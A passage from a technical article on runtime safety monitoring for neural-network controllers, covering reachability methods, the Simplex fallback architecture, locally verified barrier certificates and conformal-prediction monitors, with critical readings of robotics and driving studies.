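| 1.5 seconds | 0.47 to 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.62 |

The computed range grows from 10 to 27 centimetres, while the true range shrinks from 10 to about 2. By the third step, the computed range extends past the half-metre line, so the monitor can't confirm the rule and the robot brakes unnecessarily.

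### Why the error compounds

Intervals don't capture the connection between distance and speed, just as they don't capture connections between the units inside a network. A robot that starts at 0.95 metres drives only 0.18 metres, but the intervals also allow it to drive 0.22. Each step therefore makes the computed range 1.4 times as wide, although the true range shrinks to 0.6 times its previous width.

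With several state variables, the shape of the sets causes another loss of precision, called the *wrapping effect*. If the possible states form a square and the motion turns it by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is about 1.41 times as wide as the square. After eight such turns the true square is back where it started, but a monitor that draws a new box around the previous one after each turn has a box 16 times as wide.

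A set can also straddle a line where the policy switches from "left" to "right", and the monitor then has to follow both actions. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) studied this problem offline for aircraft collision avoidance. They divided the state space into cells and assumed that an aircraft in a cell could take any action the network chooses anywhere in that cell, and that it then moves to the worst cell within reach. To limit the resulting error, they split cells in which the network could choose more than one action. Running the network at a cell's corners often made a call to the verifier unnecessary, since two different actions already show that the cell needs splitting.

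### Keeping the sets small

The monitor can avoid the loss in the wall example by carrying a formula from step to step. It writes the starting distance as 1 + 0.05z, where z is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The speed is then 0.4 + 0.04z, and the next distance is

(1 + 0.05z) − 0.5(0.4 + 0.04z) = 0.8 + 0.03z

Both terms contain the same z, so part of the uncertainty cancels. The next two steps give 0.68 + 0.018z and 0.608 + 0.0108z, whose ranges match the true ranges exactly.

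A *zonotope* applies this idea to several state variables. It consists of a centre and a list of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own unknown factor between −1 and 1. A zonotope can represent a tilted square exactly, so rotating a square adds no error. But motion along curves bends the sets, and a zonotope has only straight sides. A *Taylor model* therefore uses a polynomial in the unknown factors, plus an interval that covers what the polynomial leaves out. Higher-degree polynomials follow the curves more closely but take longer to compute, and the number of terms grows quickly with the number of state variables.

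A monitor can also bound the policy and the motion as a single function. Li and colleagues show how to do this for one step with α,β-CROWN and then repeat it. In the wall example the combined function is 0.6d + 0.2, which preserves the connection between distance and speed. With several state variables, computing a new box at every step would still cause the wrapping effect.

Splitting helps here too. If the monitor cuts the starting range in half at 1 metre and follows each half with ordinary intervals, the third step gives distances from 0.53 to 0.68, which satisfy the rule. But two pieces are not enough to prove the fourth step, which takes four. With more state variables, the number of pieces rises much faster.

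The simplest remedy is to shorten the prediction horizon, since the error then has fewer steps to grow and every new measurement resets it. But with a shorter horizon the monitor also detects obstacles later, so the horizon has to be long enough for the fallback controller to respond.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture combines a learned controller with a fallback controller and a program that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

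The switching program lets the learned controller carry out an action only if the fallback controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. Suppose the robot's fallback controller brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, so it needs v² metres to stop from speed v. After the first half second, the robot is at least 0.73 metres from the wall and moving at no more than 0.44 metres per second. It can therefore stop within 0.19 metres, leaving at least 0.54 metres between it and the wall, so the switching program allows the action.

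This proof uses the same crude intervals that failed at the third step. It succeeds because it covers only one step of the policy's behaviour, followed by the much simpler behaviour of the brakes. Before the next action, the monitor repeats the check with a new measurement. If that check fails, the fallback controller takes over in a state from which the previous check showed that it can stop.

### What engineers must prove about the fallback controller

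The argument depends on the set of states from which the fallback controller can recover, its *region of attraction*. Engineers have to prove that, from every state in this region, the system stays safe throughout the recovery and settles in a known target set. The proof has to cover all the conditions the model allows, such as every road curvature. They also have to verify the switching program, because a faulty one could call the fallback controller too late.

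The region of recoverable states has to be an under-approximation. If it leaves out some recoverable states, the fallback controller takes over too early, but if it includes an unrecoverable one, the robot may crash. The predicted states have to be an over-approximation, so that they include every state the system could reach. The monitor checks that all the predicted states lie inside the recoverable region.

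In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do most of the prediction before deployment. Their wheeled robot must stay within 1 metre of the path it follows. They first find an ellipsoid of states around the path in which the fallback controller is provably stable. Then they divide the surrounding states into cells and use Taylor models to predict 3.5 seconds of motion from each one. They add a cell to the safe region if the whole predicted set stays within the 1-metre limit and ends inside the ellipsoid. If the proof fails, they split the cell and try again.

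The safe cells of the state space are determined separately for different ranges of path curvature, because a fallback controller that can recover on a straight path may fail on a tight bend. During operation, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and keeps only the cells that are safe for all the curvatures the robot may meet during recovery. It then predicts the state that the proposed action will lead to and checks whether that state is in one of the remaining cells.

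The offline proofs took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback controller. On the robot, a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds over 81,749 cycles, well within the 50-millisecond control interval. This maximum was measured rather than proven, and Jäger and colleagues say that a formal timing analysis is still needed.

In simulations with the same motion equations as the proof, predicting one control interval ahead was enough. The path-following fallback controller also did the normal driving in place of a learned controller, and Jäger and colleagues reversed its steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path. On the real robot, however, predicting one interval ahead led to deviations of 5.4 to 11.4 metres. The equations leave out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Only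 a prediction of 15 intervals, or 0.75 seconds, kept the robot within the limit in every configuration. Jäger and colleagues chose this margin by testing, so the proof doesn't cover it.

They also tested a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, with a prediction of 12 intervals. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path, and the fallback controller took over about once per run, for roughly a second.

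A second switching rule determines when the learned controller can take over again. In this design, that happens once the robot is inside the ellipsoid. Musau and colleagues instead wait until the learned controller has proposed safe actions for 30 control intervals in a row, which prevents rapid switching.

### When a check overruns

If a check has not finished when the next action is due, its result counts as "unknown" and the fallback controller takes over. This is safe because the previous check covered the state at the end of the current interval. Some designs store a safe sequence of commands for this case, according to Jäger and colleagues.

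The prediction also has to account for the time the check takes. If the robot moves towards the wall at 0.44 metres per second and the check takes 100 milliseconds, the robot is 4.4 centimetres closer to the wall when the check finishes. The first set therefore has to contain the states the robot could be in at that moment, rather than when the sensor took its reading.

An *anytime algorithm* makes overruns less likely by computing a rough answer first. Musau and colleagues use one that starts by covering the next second with ten time steps. If enough time remains, it starts again with steps half as long, which gives a tighter over-approximation. Each round takes about twice as long as the last, so the program can estimate whether another will fit. Every completed round is sound, so the only possible harm from stopping early is more false alarms.

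### Earlier tests on racing cars

Reachability analysis was long too slow for runtime monitoring. In *Assured runtime monitoring and planning* (2020), Yel, Carpenter and colleagues wrote that it was hard to deploy because of the amount of computation it required, especially for systems with complicated dynamics.

Musau and colleagues reduced the computation needed by leaving the network out of the prediction. The controller on their one-tenth-scale F1/10 cars chooses an action 20 times a second. The monitor predicts the path the car would take if it kept the proposed action for a whole second, encloses that path in boxes, and checks the boxes against the walls, the obstacles and the predicted paths of other cars. This works for any controller, including a large network that steers from camera images.

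The network may choose a different action after 50 milliseconds, so the prediction describes the car's actual behaviour only up to then. Predicting the rest of the second gives the car room to stop, but it doesn't prove that the fallback controller can stop the car within that room. Musau and colleagues did not verify this controller, a slower version of an existing obstacle-avoidance program, and note that a full guarantee would require doing so.

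Each controller ran in 60 one-minute simulations without the Simplex architecture and 60 with it. The table shows the total number of runs with a collision across all speeds and traffic settings.

| Controller | Collisions without Simplex | Collisions with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Obstacle avoider | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

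Simplex helped the path follower and the camera network greatly, but the obstacle avoider did worse with it. The obstacle avoider collided ten times with Simplex running, all in the same traffic setting at 0.5 metres per second, where it had no collisions without Simplex. The other cars also drove at 0.5 metres per second, but the fallback controller was limited to 0.3, so they may have hit the car from behind. Musau and colleagues later eliminated all collisions by predicting much further ahead, but the fallback controller then drove far more of the time.

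The monitor had 25 milliseconds for each check, half the control interval. On the car's own computer, checks took about 10 milliseconds on average and exceeded the limit in at most 0.03 per cent of cases. On a laptop running the simulation, they exceeded the limit in up to 2.8 per cent of cases, or about 34 times a minute. Ordinary Linux doesn't guarantee that a program finishes on time, so even the lower rate doesn't prove that the monitor will always meet its deadline.

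Uncertainty about the car's motion and position made the predictions much less useful. When the motion model's parameters could be wrong by 20 per cent, the predicted set covered five times as much area as with exact parameters, and the camera network drove 63 per cent of the time, down from 80 per cent. When the parameters could be wrong by 40 per cent and the car also had to estimate its own position, the network drove only 18 per cent of the time.

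### The Turtlebot study

In *Case Study*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) included the network in the prediction. They simulated a Turtlebot 3, the small wheeled robot from the training experiments, in an area enclosed by 5-metre walls. Its policy network has two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs, takes in the robot's position and heading, and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. The network learned to make a left turn from 100 obstacle-free demonstrations. In the tests, they placed obstacles of random size on the robot's route, which the lidar could detect but the network could not.

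The monitor used POLAR-Express, a program that passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer and then through the motion equations. If the predicted set overlapped an obstacle, a fallback controller steered the robot around it at a constant distance. Meanwhile, the monitor kept predicting where the network would steer the robot, and returned control to the network once that path was clear.

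This rule is weaker than the full Simplex rule because it doesn't check whether the fallback controller can recover from the predicted states. Yang and colleagues assume that it always can. They also mention that the fallback controller could take the robot to a state from which the network can't resume its task.

The simulation called the monitor every 0.2 seconds. With a prediction of 10 steps, the average check finished in time if the polynomials had degree 3 or less. With 15 steps, the average check took 0.26 seconds, which is too long. These are averages, so individual checks may have overrun even in the settings reported as fast enough. The robot's top speed is 0.22 metres per second, so it moves less than 5 centimetres in 0.2 seconds. A slightly late result may therefore do little harm, although a faster robot would have much less margin.

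Longer predictions also meant that the fallback controller drove for more of the time, 27 per cent with 10 steps and 32 per cent with 30. Dividing the fallback controller's driving times by these shares gives a total task time of about 78 seconds with 10 steps and 89 seconds with 30.

The study shows example routes on which the monitored robot avoids one or more obstacles, but it doesn't give collision rates with or without the monitor. The network had no information about obstacles, so without the monitor the robot would presumably have hit any that blocked its path. The examples show that the switching can work, but there are too few to estimate how often it fails.

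### Faster predictions and new kinds of sets in 2026

Recent work reduces the computation time and the growth of the sets. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a program that runs on a graphics processor. It restricts Taylor models to a fixed number of terms so that the processor can handle many sets at once. For each control interval, it bounds the policy with CROWN and then computes the motion. Earlier programs typically put a box around the states before bounding the network, which loses the connection between state and action. DiffReach keeps this connection by using the same unknown factors for both, like the z in the wall example.

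On one benchmark, a prediction took 2.1 milliseconds. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces raised this to 4.8 milliseconds and reduced the volume of the predicted set by 70 per cent. Larger systems took longer:

| Simulated system | State variables | Prediction | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with 10 joints | 40 | 1 second | 53 milliseconds |
| The same arm, 64 pieces | 40 | 1 second | 119 milliseconds |
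| Swarm of six quadrotors | 72 | 2 seconds | 198 milliseconds |

The arm's prediction fits within a control interval of 0.1 seconds if the program doesn't split the set. The swarm's prediction would need an interval of more than 0.2 seconds to leave time for the monitor to read the sensors and compare the sets with obstacles. Shen and Chou measured these times on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card that a small robot could not easily carry.

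Faster computation does not stop the sets from growing. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, the predicted sets typically had 1.9 times the volume estimated by sampling. At five times the horizon, the ratio was 18.6, excluding the 42 per cent of predictions in which the set became infinitely large. Splitting reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24 per cent.

Shen and Chou also used DiffReach to plan the movements of a real robot arm about ten times a second. The planner predicts the outcomes of many action sequences and penalises those whose predicted sets reach unsafe states. The penalty makes such a plan less likely but doesn't rule it out, and no fallback controller takes over if every plan is unsafe. The test shows that the predictions are fast enough for a real control loop, but it isn't a test of a Simplex monitor.

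*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) replaces Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials. A Taylor polynomial matches a function closely near one point but can be far off elsewhere, which is a problem when the set is wide. Chebyshev polynomials spread the error across the whole range. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, the Taylor bounds of degree 10 were 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev bounds were 1.3 times as wide.

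In two simulated control systems, the Taylor sets grew too large to use after 17 and 21 steps, while the new method's Chebyshev sets stayed usable for all 100. But Xie and Alanwar chose starting sets that only the new method could handle. On such systems, the largest starting set it could certify was 9 to 22 per cent wider than with Taylor polynomials. It had no advantage for a controller made of ReLUs, like most of the policies described so far. The experiments compare the size of the sets each method can certify, so they don't establish whether the new method can finish within a control interval.

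## Can a safety certificate be verified only near the current state?

A look-ahead check covers only a few seconds, and its predicted sets of states grow with every step. A barrier function can guarantee safety with no time limit because it restricts how the system moves from each state, without predicting where the system will end up. Engineers normally have to prove that this restriction holds for the whole state space before deployment. Henzinger and colleagues instead prove it during operation, and only for states that the system could reach soon.

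### The three conditions

A barrier function B assigns a number to every state. Let F(x) be the rate and direction in which the state x changes under the policy. The system stays safe if B meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every state where the system may start.
2. B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
3. ∇B(x)·F(x) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 at every state where B(x) ≥ 0.

The term ∇B(x)·F(x) is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. The function α is strictly increasing with α(0) = 0, and the simplest choice is α(b) = b. The third condition lets B fall while it is positive, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero B can't fall, so it never becomes negative and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

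Suppose the robot approaching a wall adjusts its speed continuously, driving at 0.8(d − 0.5) metres per second when the wall is d metres away. It starts at least 1 metre from the wall and must never get closer than 0.5 metres. The function B = d − 0.5 meets the first two conditions. B falls at a rate of 0.8B, so with α(b) = b the left side of the third condition is −0.8B + B = 0.2B, which is never negative while B ≥ 0. This proves that the robot never gets closer than 0.5 metres.

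A function whose conditions prove a property in this way is called a *certificate*. Some papers reverse the signs, so negative values mark the safe set.

### Why a learned certificate needs its own proof

For complicated systems, engineers often train a second network to serve as B. The training program samples states and adjusts the weights when a condition fails at one of them. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) points out that a low training error doesn't prove that the conditions hold between the samples. If a condition fails somewhere, the network can give a positive value to a state from which the system will crash.

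In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 24 certificates and found that seven were invalid. The checks took from 4 seconds for a system with two state variables to 8.6 hours for one with six, although the certificate that took longest to check had only 24 ReLUs.

Most of this work is along the boundary where B = 0. The boundary passes through many small regions, each with its own pattern of on and off ReLUs and its own linear formula. For a spacecraft rendezvous problem with six state variables, Zhang and colleagues counted 2,868 such regions in a certificate with two layers of eight ReLUs. A certificate with two layers of 16 had 204,175, even though its training included a mild penalty on their number. A stronger penalty cut this to 13,930.

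Full verification is becoming faster. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) reports proofs for larger networks than verifiers based on logic solvers can handle. For the certificates by Clement and colleagues, which have two layers of 32 ReLUs, the final exact proof took 3 to 70 seconds on average, depending on the system. A full proof is better when it is feasible, because the monitor then only has to evaluate the certificate. Local verification is for certificates too large to prove in advance.

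### Checking only the region ahead

The monitor by Henzinger and colleagues has two parts. The first computes an over-approximation of the states the system could reach within a set time. The second, a verifier, checks whether the certificate's conditions hold throughout that region. Engineers can replace either part, for example by using one of the reachability methods from the previous section for the first.

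The earlier figures of a trillion and a hundred grid points come from a general formula. If the quantity the verifier checks changes by at most L per unit of distance and an error of c is acceptable, the grid points can be c/L apart. A state space with d dimensions of length 1 then needs about (L/c)ᵈ points, while a path of length 1 needs about L/c.

However, the smaller figure applies to a known path. Because the future path is unknown, the monitor has to check a region around it, which generally has as many dimensions as the state space. If the region is a tenth as wide as the state space in each of six dimensions, a grid with L/c = 100 needs 10⁶ points. That is a millionth of the full grid but 10,000 times as many points as for a known path, and the monitor has to repeat the check at every observation. The number of points also still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

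### Why each check looks 2ε + h ahead

A warning is useful only if the fallback controller has time to act on it. Let h be the time the controller needs, and let ε now be the time between observations. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor always warns in time if each check covers the next 2ε + h and finishes in less than ε.

Suppose ε is 0.1 seconds and h is 1 second. A check that starts at time 0 covers the period up to 1.2 seconds (h + 2ε) and finishes before 0.1. The next check starts at 0.1 seconds and finishes before 0.2. If this second check fails, the warning arrives by 0.2 seconds, at least one second before the first check's guarantee ends. If it passes, it extends the guarantee to 1.3 seconds, and the same argument applies to the third check. One ε covers the computation and the other covers the wait for the next result. The system also needs an initial check before it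 starts, covering the first 1.1 seconds (ε + h).

If a check takes longer than ε, the monitor can still start a new one at every observation by running several in parallel, but each must cover a longer period. A check that takes at most T must cover T + ε + h, because its guarantee must last until the next result arrives. In the example, if T is 0.3 seconds, each check must cover 1.4 seconds and three run at once. Covering a longer period also enlarges the region, which makes the check slower.

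The theorem also assumes that the predicted region contains the true path and that the verifier never passes an invalid certificate. Engineers have to prove separately that the fallback controller can recover within h.

### Following the boundary of a ReLU certificate

For ReLU certificates, the monitor doesn't need a grid. It looks for places where the system might cross the boundary B = 0:

1. Expand the set of reachable states step by step, using the known limits on the policy's actions. If the set contains no unsafe state by the end of the horizon, return "safe" without checking the certificate.
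2. If the set does contain an unsafe state, search along the line from the current state to that unsafe state for a point where B = 0.
3. Find the pattern of on and off ReLUs at this point, and check the certificate's conditions in the region that has this pattern.
4. Move on to neighbouring regions, whose patterns differ in one ReLU, and check those that overlap the reachable set. Continue until none are left or the horizon ends. If any region fails, call the fallback controller.

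Within one region, B has a constant gradient w. The main condition on the boundary is then w·F(x) ≥ 0, which means the system isn't moving towards negative values of B. A computer can check this quickly when the motion is linear, because the inequality is then linear in x. Nonlinear motion makes the check harder.

The monitor also imposes extra conditions where regions meet. Ren and colleagues later proved that a complete check doesn't need these conditions, because the boundary is safe exactly when w·F(x) ≥ 0 holds in every region that the boundary properly crosses or that has the boundary as a face. If n regions meet at a point, their method checks at most n conditions there, while an earlier exact method had to consider up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of regions. Applying their result locally could make the monitor faster.

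There are two gaps between the theorem and this algorithm. The printed conditions contain the policy's action, but the monitor treats the policy as a black box and has access only to the limits on its actions. The paper doesn't specify whether the monitor requires the inequality to hold for every permitted action, which is very strict, or for at least one, which proves only that a safe action exists. The search also starts from a single boundary point and spreads through neighbouring regions, so it could miss part of the boundary if the boundary has several separate pieces within the reachable set.

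### The satellite docking study

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor in a simulation in which one satellite approaches another and must stay within its line of sight. The state consists of the relative position and velocity in three dimensions, and the controller sets the thrust every 0.1 seconds. They compared four certificates on 323 simulated runs from random starting states. For static verification, meaning a proof for the whole boundary before operation, they used SEEV, the tool by Zhang and colleagues.

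| Certificate | Static verification | Traces flagged, 4-second horizon | Traces flagged, 20-second horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 ReLUs | valid, 50 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 | valid, 253 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 | no result after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 | invalid, 6 seconds | 5 | 181 |

The monitor found violations in the eight-layer certificate, which static verification had failed to settle in two hours. Static verification was already fast for the 16-layer certificate, because one counterexample is enough to reject a certificate. For this network, the monitor flagged 5 traces at a horizon of 40 steps, 31 at 80, 68 at 120, 124 at 160 and 181 at 200.

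### Can an average time satisfy the theorem?

Across all configurations, the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. But the theorem holds only if every check finishes in time, and the paper doesn't report the maximum time. As with the cascade of checkers, a few checks could take far too long even if the average is low.

Checks are also most likely to be slow when the system is close to the boundary, which is when they matter most. Henzinger and colleagues note that the monitor may then have to verify many more regions.

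The overrun rule from the previous section would make the monitor safe without a limit on computing time. If a late check counts as a warning, the fallback controller still has the full time h left from the previous check's guarantee. The published algorithm has no such rule, so the reported averages show that the method is fast enough to be practical, but not that it meets the theorem's timing condition.

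### How many of the warnings were false?

A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere in the predicted region, but the system may never go there, and it may remain safe if it does. For example, if the robot approached the wall at 1.2(d − 0.5) metres per second, it would never cross the half-metre line. But with α(b) = b, the third condition would become −0.2B ≥ 0, which is false whenever B is positive, so the certificate would be invalid for this choice of α.

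The docking study doesn't report how many flagged traces became unsafe, but its figures suggest an upper limit. A sound monitor with a 4-second horizon flags every trace that is about to become unsafe, and for the 16-layer certificate it flagged only five traces. If the monitor followed each trace to its end and the traces were the same at every horizon, at most five could have become unsafe. At least 176 of the 181 warnings at the longest horizon would then have been false alarms about safety, even though each correctly identified a fault in the certificate.

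At each of the five horizons, the 8-layer and 16-layer certificates produced no warning on the same number of traces (318, 292, 255, 199 and 142). The monitor checks a certificate only if the reachable set contains an unsafe state, and whether it does is independent of the certificate. Most likely, these traces passed because the reachable set never contained an unsafe state, and both certificates failed nearly every time the monitor checked them. If so, a plain look-ahead check would have given almost the same warnings.

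A valid certificate can prevent many of these false alarms. The two small certificates passed all 323 traces, although the reachable set probably contained unsafe states in about 181 of them at the longest horizon. But static verification had already proved both certificates valid. The study therefore has no clear example of a certificate that is invalid somewhere but holds where the system needs it, which is the case that would best justify local verification.

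### Limiting false alarms in random systems

When a system moves partly at random, a single step can't show that a certificate is wrong. A *supermartingale certificate* only has to fall by a certain amount on average, so it may rise on any one step. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) monitor such certificates by betting against them.

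In a version of their example, a robot climbs a hill, and each step either takes it one unit forward or makes it slip one unit back. The certificate is the distance to the target. The proof relies on the robot slipping on only a quarter of its steps, so the distance should fall by half a unit per step on average. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 20. With a stake of one half, each slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot does slip on a quarter of its steps, the expected wealth stays at 1, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. If it slipped on half its steps, the monitor would typically raise the alarm after about 32 steps.

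This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5 per cent, even over an endless run. A false alarm here is one raised before the system has violated the certificate's condition, so a correct alarm does not necessarily mean the system is in danger.

Small violations can take a long time to detect. In one test, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller by 5 per cent, which violated the condition at every step, but their three monitors raised an alarm in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20 per cent, all three monitors detected the violation in every run, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations. The method checks only steps that have already happened, so it is better suited to discovering that a model no longer fits than to preventing an imminent collision.

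### Retraining on monitored violations

Violations found by a monitor can also serve as training data. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) record states that violate the safety rule or a certificate condition, then retrain the policy and the certificate on them. They don't need the equations of motion, because they estimate the rate of change of B from two successive observations:

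(B(xₙ₊₁) − B(xₙ)) / (tₙ₊₁ − tₙ)

A second version of the monitor estimates how soon a violation could occur, by searching for the accelerations that would cause one soonest. The search uses gradient descent and may miss those accelerations, so the estimate is not a guaranteed lower bound on the remaining time.

They tested the method on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The table compares the original networks with networks retrained on 1,000 monitored runs, with results averaged over 50 new runs.

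| Training data added | New states | Time outside the unsafe set | Time that the third condition held |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | – |
| Safety and certificate violations | 548 | 99.13% | 90.66% |

Certificate violations were evidently useful training data, since they led to a safer policy using fewer new states. But the repaired drone still spent around one second of each run, which lasts about two minutes, in the unsafe set. The third condition also failed about 9 per cent of the time, so the repaired certificate doesn't prove safety.

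Yu and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee that the repaired policy is correct, and that it could perform worse than the original, although this never happened in their experiments. The repair loop stops when the monitor finds no more violations, but this is evidence only about the runs the monitor has observed. A repaired certificate therefore needs the same verification as a new one.

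### Repair with a proof

A later method can guarantee the result of a repair if engineers know the equations of motion. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a system whose certificate was valid until a new permanent obstacle appeared. The method draws a box around the obstacle and repairs the certificate only inside it.

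The repair first changes only the last layer of the certificate network. The certificate's value is then a weighted sum of fixed quantities, so its conditions are linear in the weights and a linear program can search for weights that satisfy them. The program imposes the conditions at grid points, with a safety margin computed from Lipschitz constants that is large enough to cover the states between the points. If no suitable weights exist, the method also adjusts the policy inside the box, and if that fails, it retrains both networks there. Finally, the method checks the states where the system enters or leaves the box to ensure that the old and new certificates together prove safety.

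This worked for all five new obstacles in each of four simulated systems. The first repair took between 50 and 932 seconds, depending on the system. By the third obstacle, the method could reuse an earlier repair and needed only 11 to 86 seconds. Retraining from scratch succeeded only for the first obstacle in three of the systems and took 17.3 times as long on average. The repaired policies earned 16.2 per cent less reward than the original.

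Even the fastest repair takes far longer than a control interval, so the system has to stop or rely on a fallback controller in the meantime. The grid also limits the method to boxes with few dimensions. The proof relies on the obstacle's reported position and size. If the sensors underestimate its size, the repaired certificate may allow the system to hit the part they missed.

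## What can be guaranteed when there is no model of the environment?

Look-ahead checks need equations for how the robot and its surroundings move. Nobody has such equations for pedestrians or other drivers, but engineers often have recordings of earlier runs. A neural network can learn from these recordings to predict the next few seconds, but its predictions come with no error bound. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses the network's past errors to calculate a margin that covers the next error with a chosen probability. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) built a runtime monitor on this idea in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*.

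### From past errors to a margin

Suppose a self-driving van must stay at least 10 metres from the car ahead for the next 5 seconds. A predictor forecasts both positions every half second, and the monitor takes the smallest predicted gap. Engineers calibrate the monitor in three steps:

1. Record many runs of the van and train the predictor on some of them.
2. On each of the other k runs, the calibration runs, subtract the actual smallest gap from the predicted one. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
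3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the p-th one as the margin C, where

p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration runs and δ = 5 per cent, p is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.8 metres, the monitor subtracts 1.8 metres from every prediction. A predicted gap of 13 metres becomes 11.2, and the verdict is "safe", while a predicted gap of 11.5 metres becomes 9.7, and the verdict is "unknown".

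The new run's error and the 99 old ones make 100 in total. If the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it has a 5 per cent chance of being among the five largest, and only then can it exceed C. This holds however poor the predictor is, though a poor one leads to a wider margin. A finite margin requires at least 19 old runs for a failure level of 5 per cent, and at least 999 for 0.1 per cent.

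The ranking assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the data is equally likely (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023, *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*). Separate runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. A winter run is not exchangeable with summer runs, and neither are successive moments of one run with each other, because on a slippery stretch one large error tends to follow another.

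### Rules about time

*Signal temporal logic*, or STL, extends the method to more complicated rules. It combines conditions on the state with words such as "and", "not", "until", "always" and "eventually", and attaches time windows to them. The van's rule is

always during [0, 5]: distance − 10 ≥ 0

Every STL rule also has a *robustness*, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if the run violates it. For "always" it is the lowest value in the time window, and for "eventually" the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. If the closest the van gets is 13 metres, the robustness of its rule is 3.

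Lindemann and colleagues' *direct method* computes the robustness of the predicted run and subtracts a margin based on past errors in predicted robustness, as the monitor did with the gap. If the rule changes, engineers have to recompute the margin, but they can use the same calibration runs and predictor.

The *indirect method* gives each predicted time step its own margin, then computes the worst robustness that these margins allow. This lets an operator see which part of the rule might fail and when. But all the margins have to hold at once, so the method divides δ by the number of steps. For the van's ten steps, that leaves 0.5 per cent each, which requires at least 199 calibration runs.

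For a distance rule, Lindemann and colleagues state that the error in the gap is at most the margin on the state. This bound is too small if the state contains both positions. If each vehicle is 1 metre closer to the other than predicted, the straight-line error in the state is √2, or about 1.4 metres, but the gap is 2 metres smaller than predicted. The monitor should therefore multiply the margin by √2.

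*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) adopts a method by Cleaveland and colleagues that avoids dividing δ. The method multiplies the error at each step by a weight and ranks the runs by their largest weighted error. Later steps usually have larger errors, so they get smaller weights. Engineers choose the weights using separate runs, and 99 calibration runs are then again enough for all ten steps.

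### An aircraft and a simulated car

The 2023 experiments used LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, as predictors. In the first, a simulated F-16 fighter with a conventional controller performed a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. Its altitude had to stay above 750 metres for the next 2 seconds. In the second, two neural controllers, one trained by imitation and one using a learned barrier function, steered a car through a long left turn in the driving simulator CARLA. The car had to stay within 2.25 metres of the lane centre, and after drifting more than 1.25 metres it had to return promptly and stay close for 5 seconds.

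Lindemann and colleagues set δ to 5 per cent and tested the direct method once on each of 100 new runs.

| Controller and rule | Calibration runs | Error within the margin | False "safe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 5,680 | 96 of 100 | 0 |
| Car (imitation), stay in lane | 200 | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Car (barrier), stay in lane | 200 | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Car (imitation), return to centre | 200 | 98 of 100 | 1 |
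| Car (barrier), return to centre | 200 | 92 of 100 | 2 |

The results agree with the theory, since 92 is within the variation expected from 200 calibration runs and 100 tests. False "safe" verdicts were rarer than errors beyond the margin, because an optimistic prediction still gives the right verdict when the rule is easily satisfied. The counts don't show how often the monitor returned "unknown", so they don't establish how useful it would be on the road.

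The indirect method also gave no false "safe" verdicts for the F-16, but its estimates were more conservative. With 200 time steps, each step's failure level was only 0.025 per cent. The formula then gives p = 5,680, so the margin at every step was the largest error in the calibration data. CARLA had too few calibration runs for this method.

### What the 5 per cent refers to

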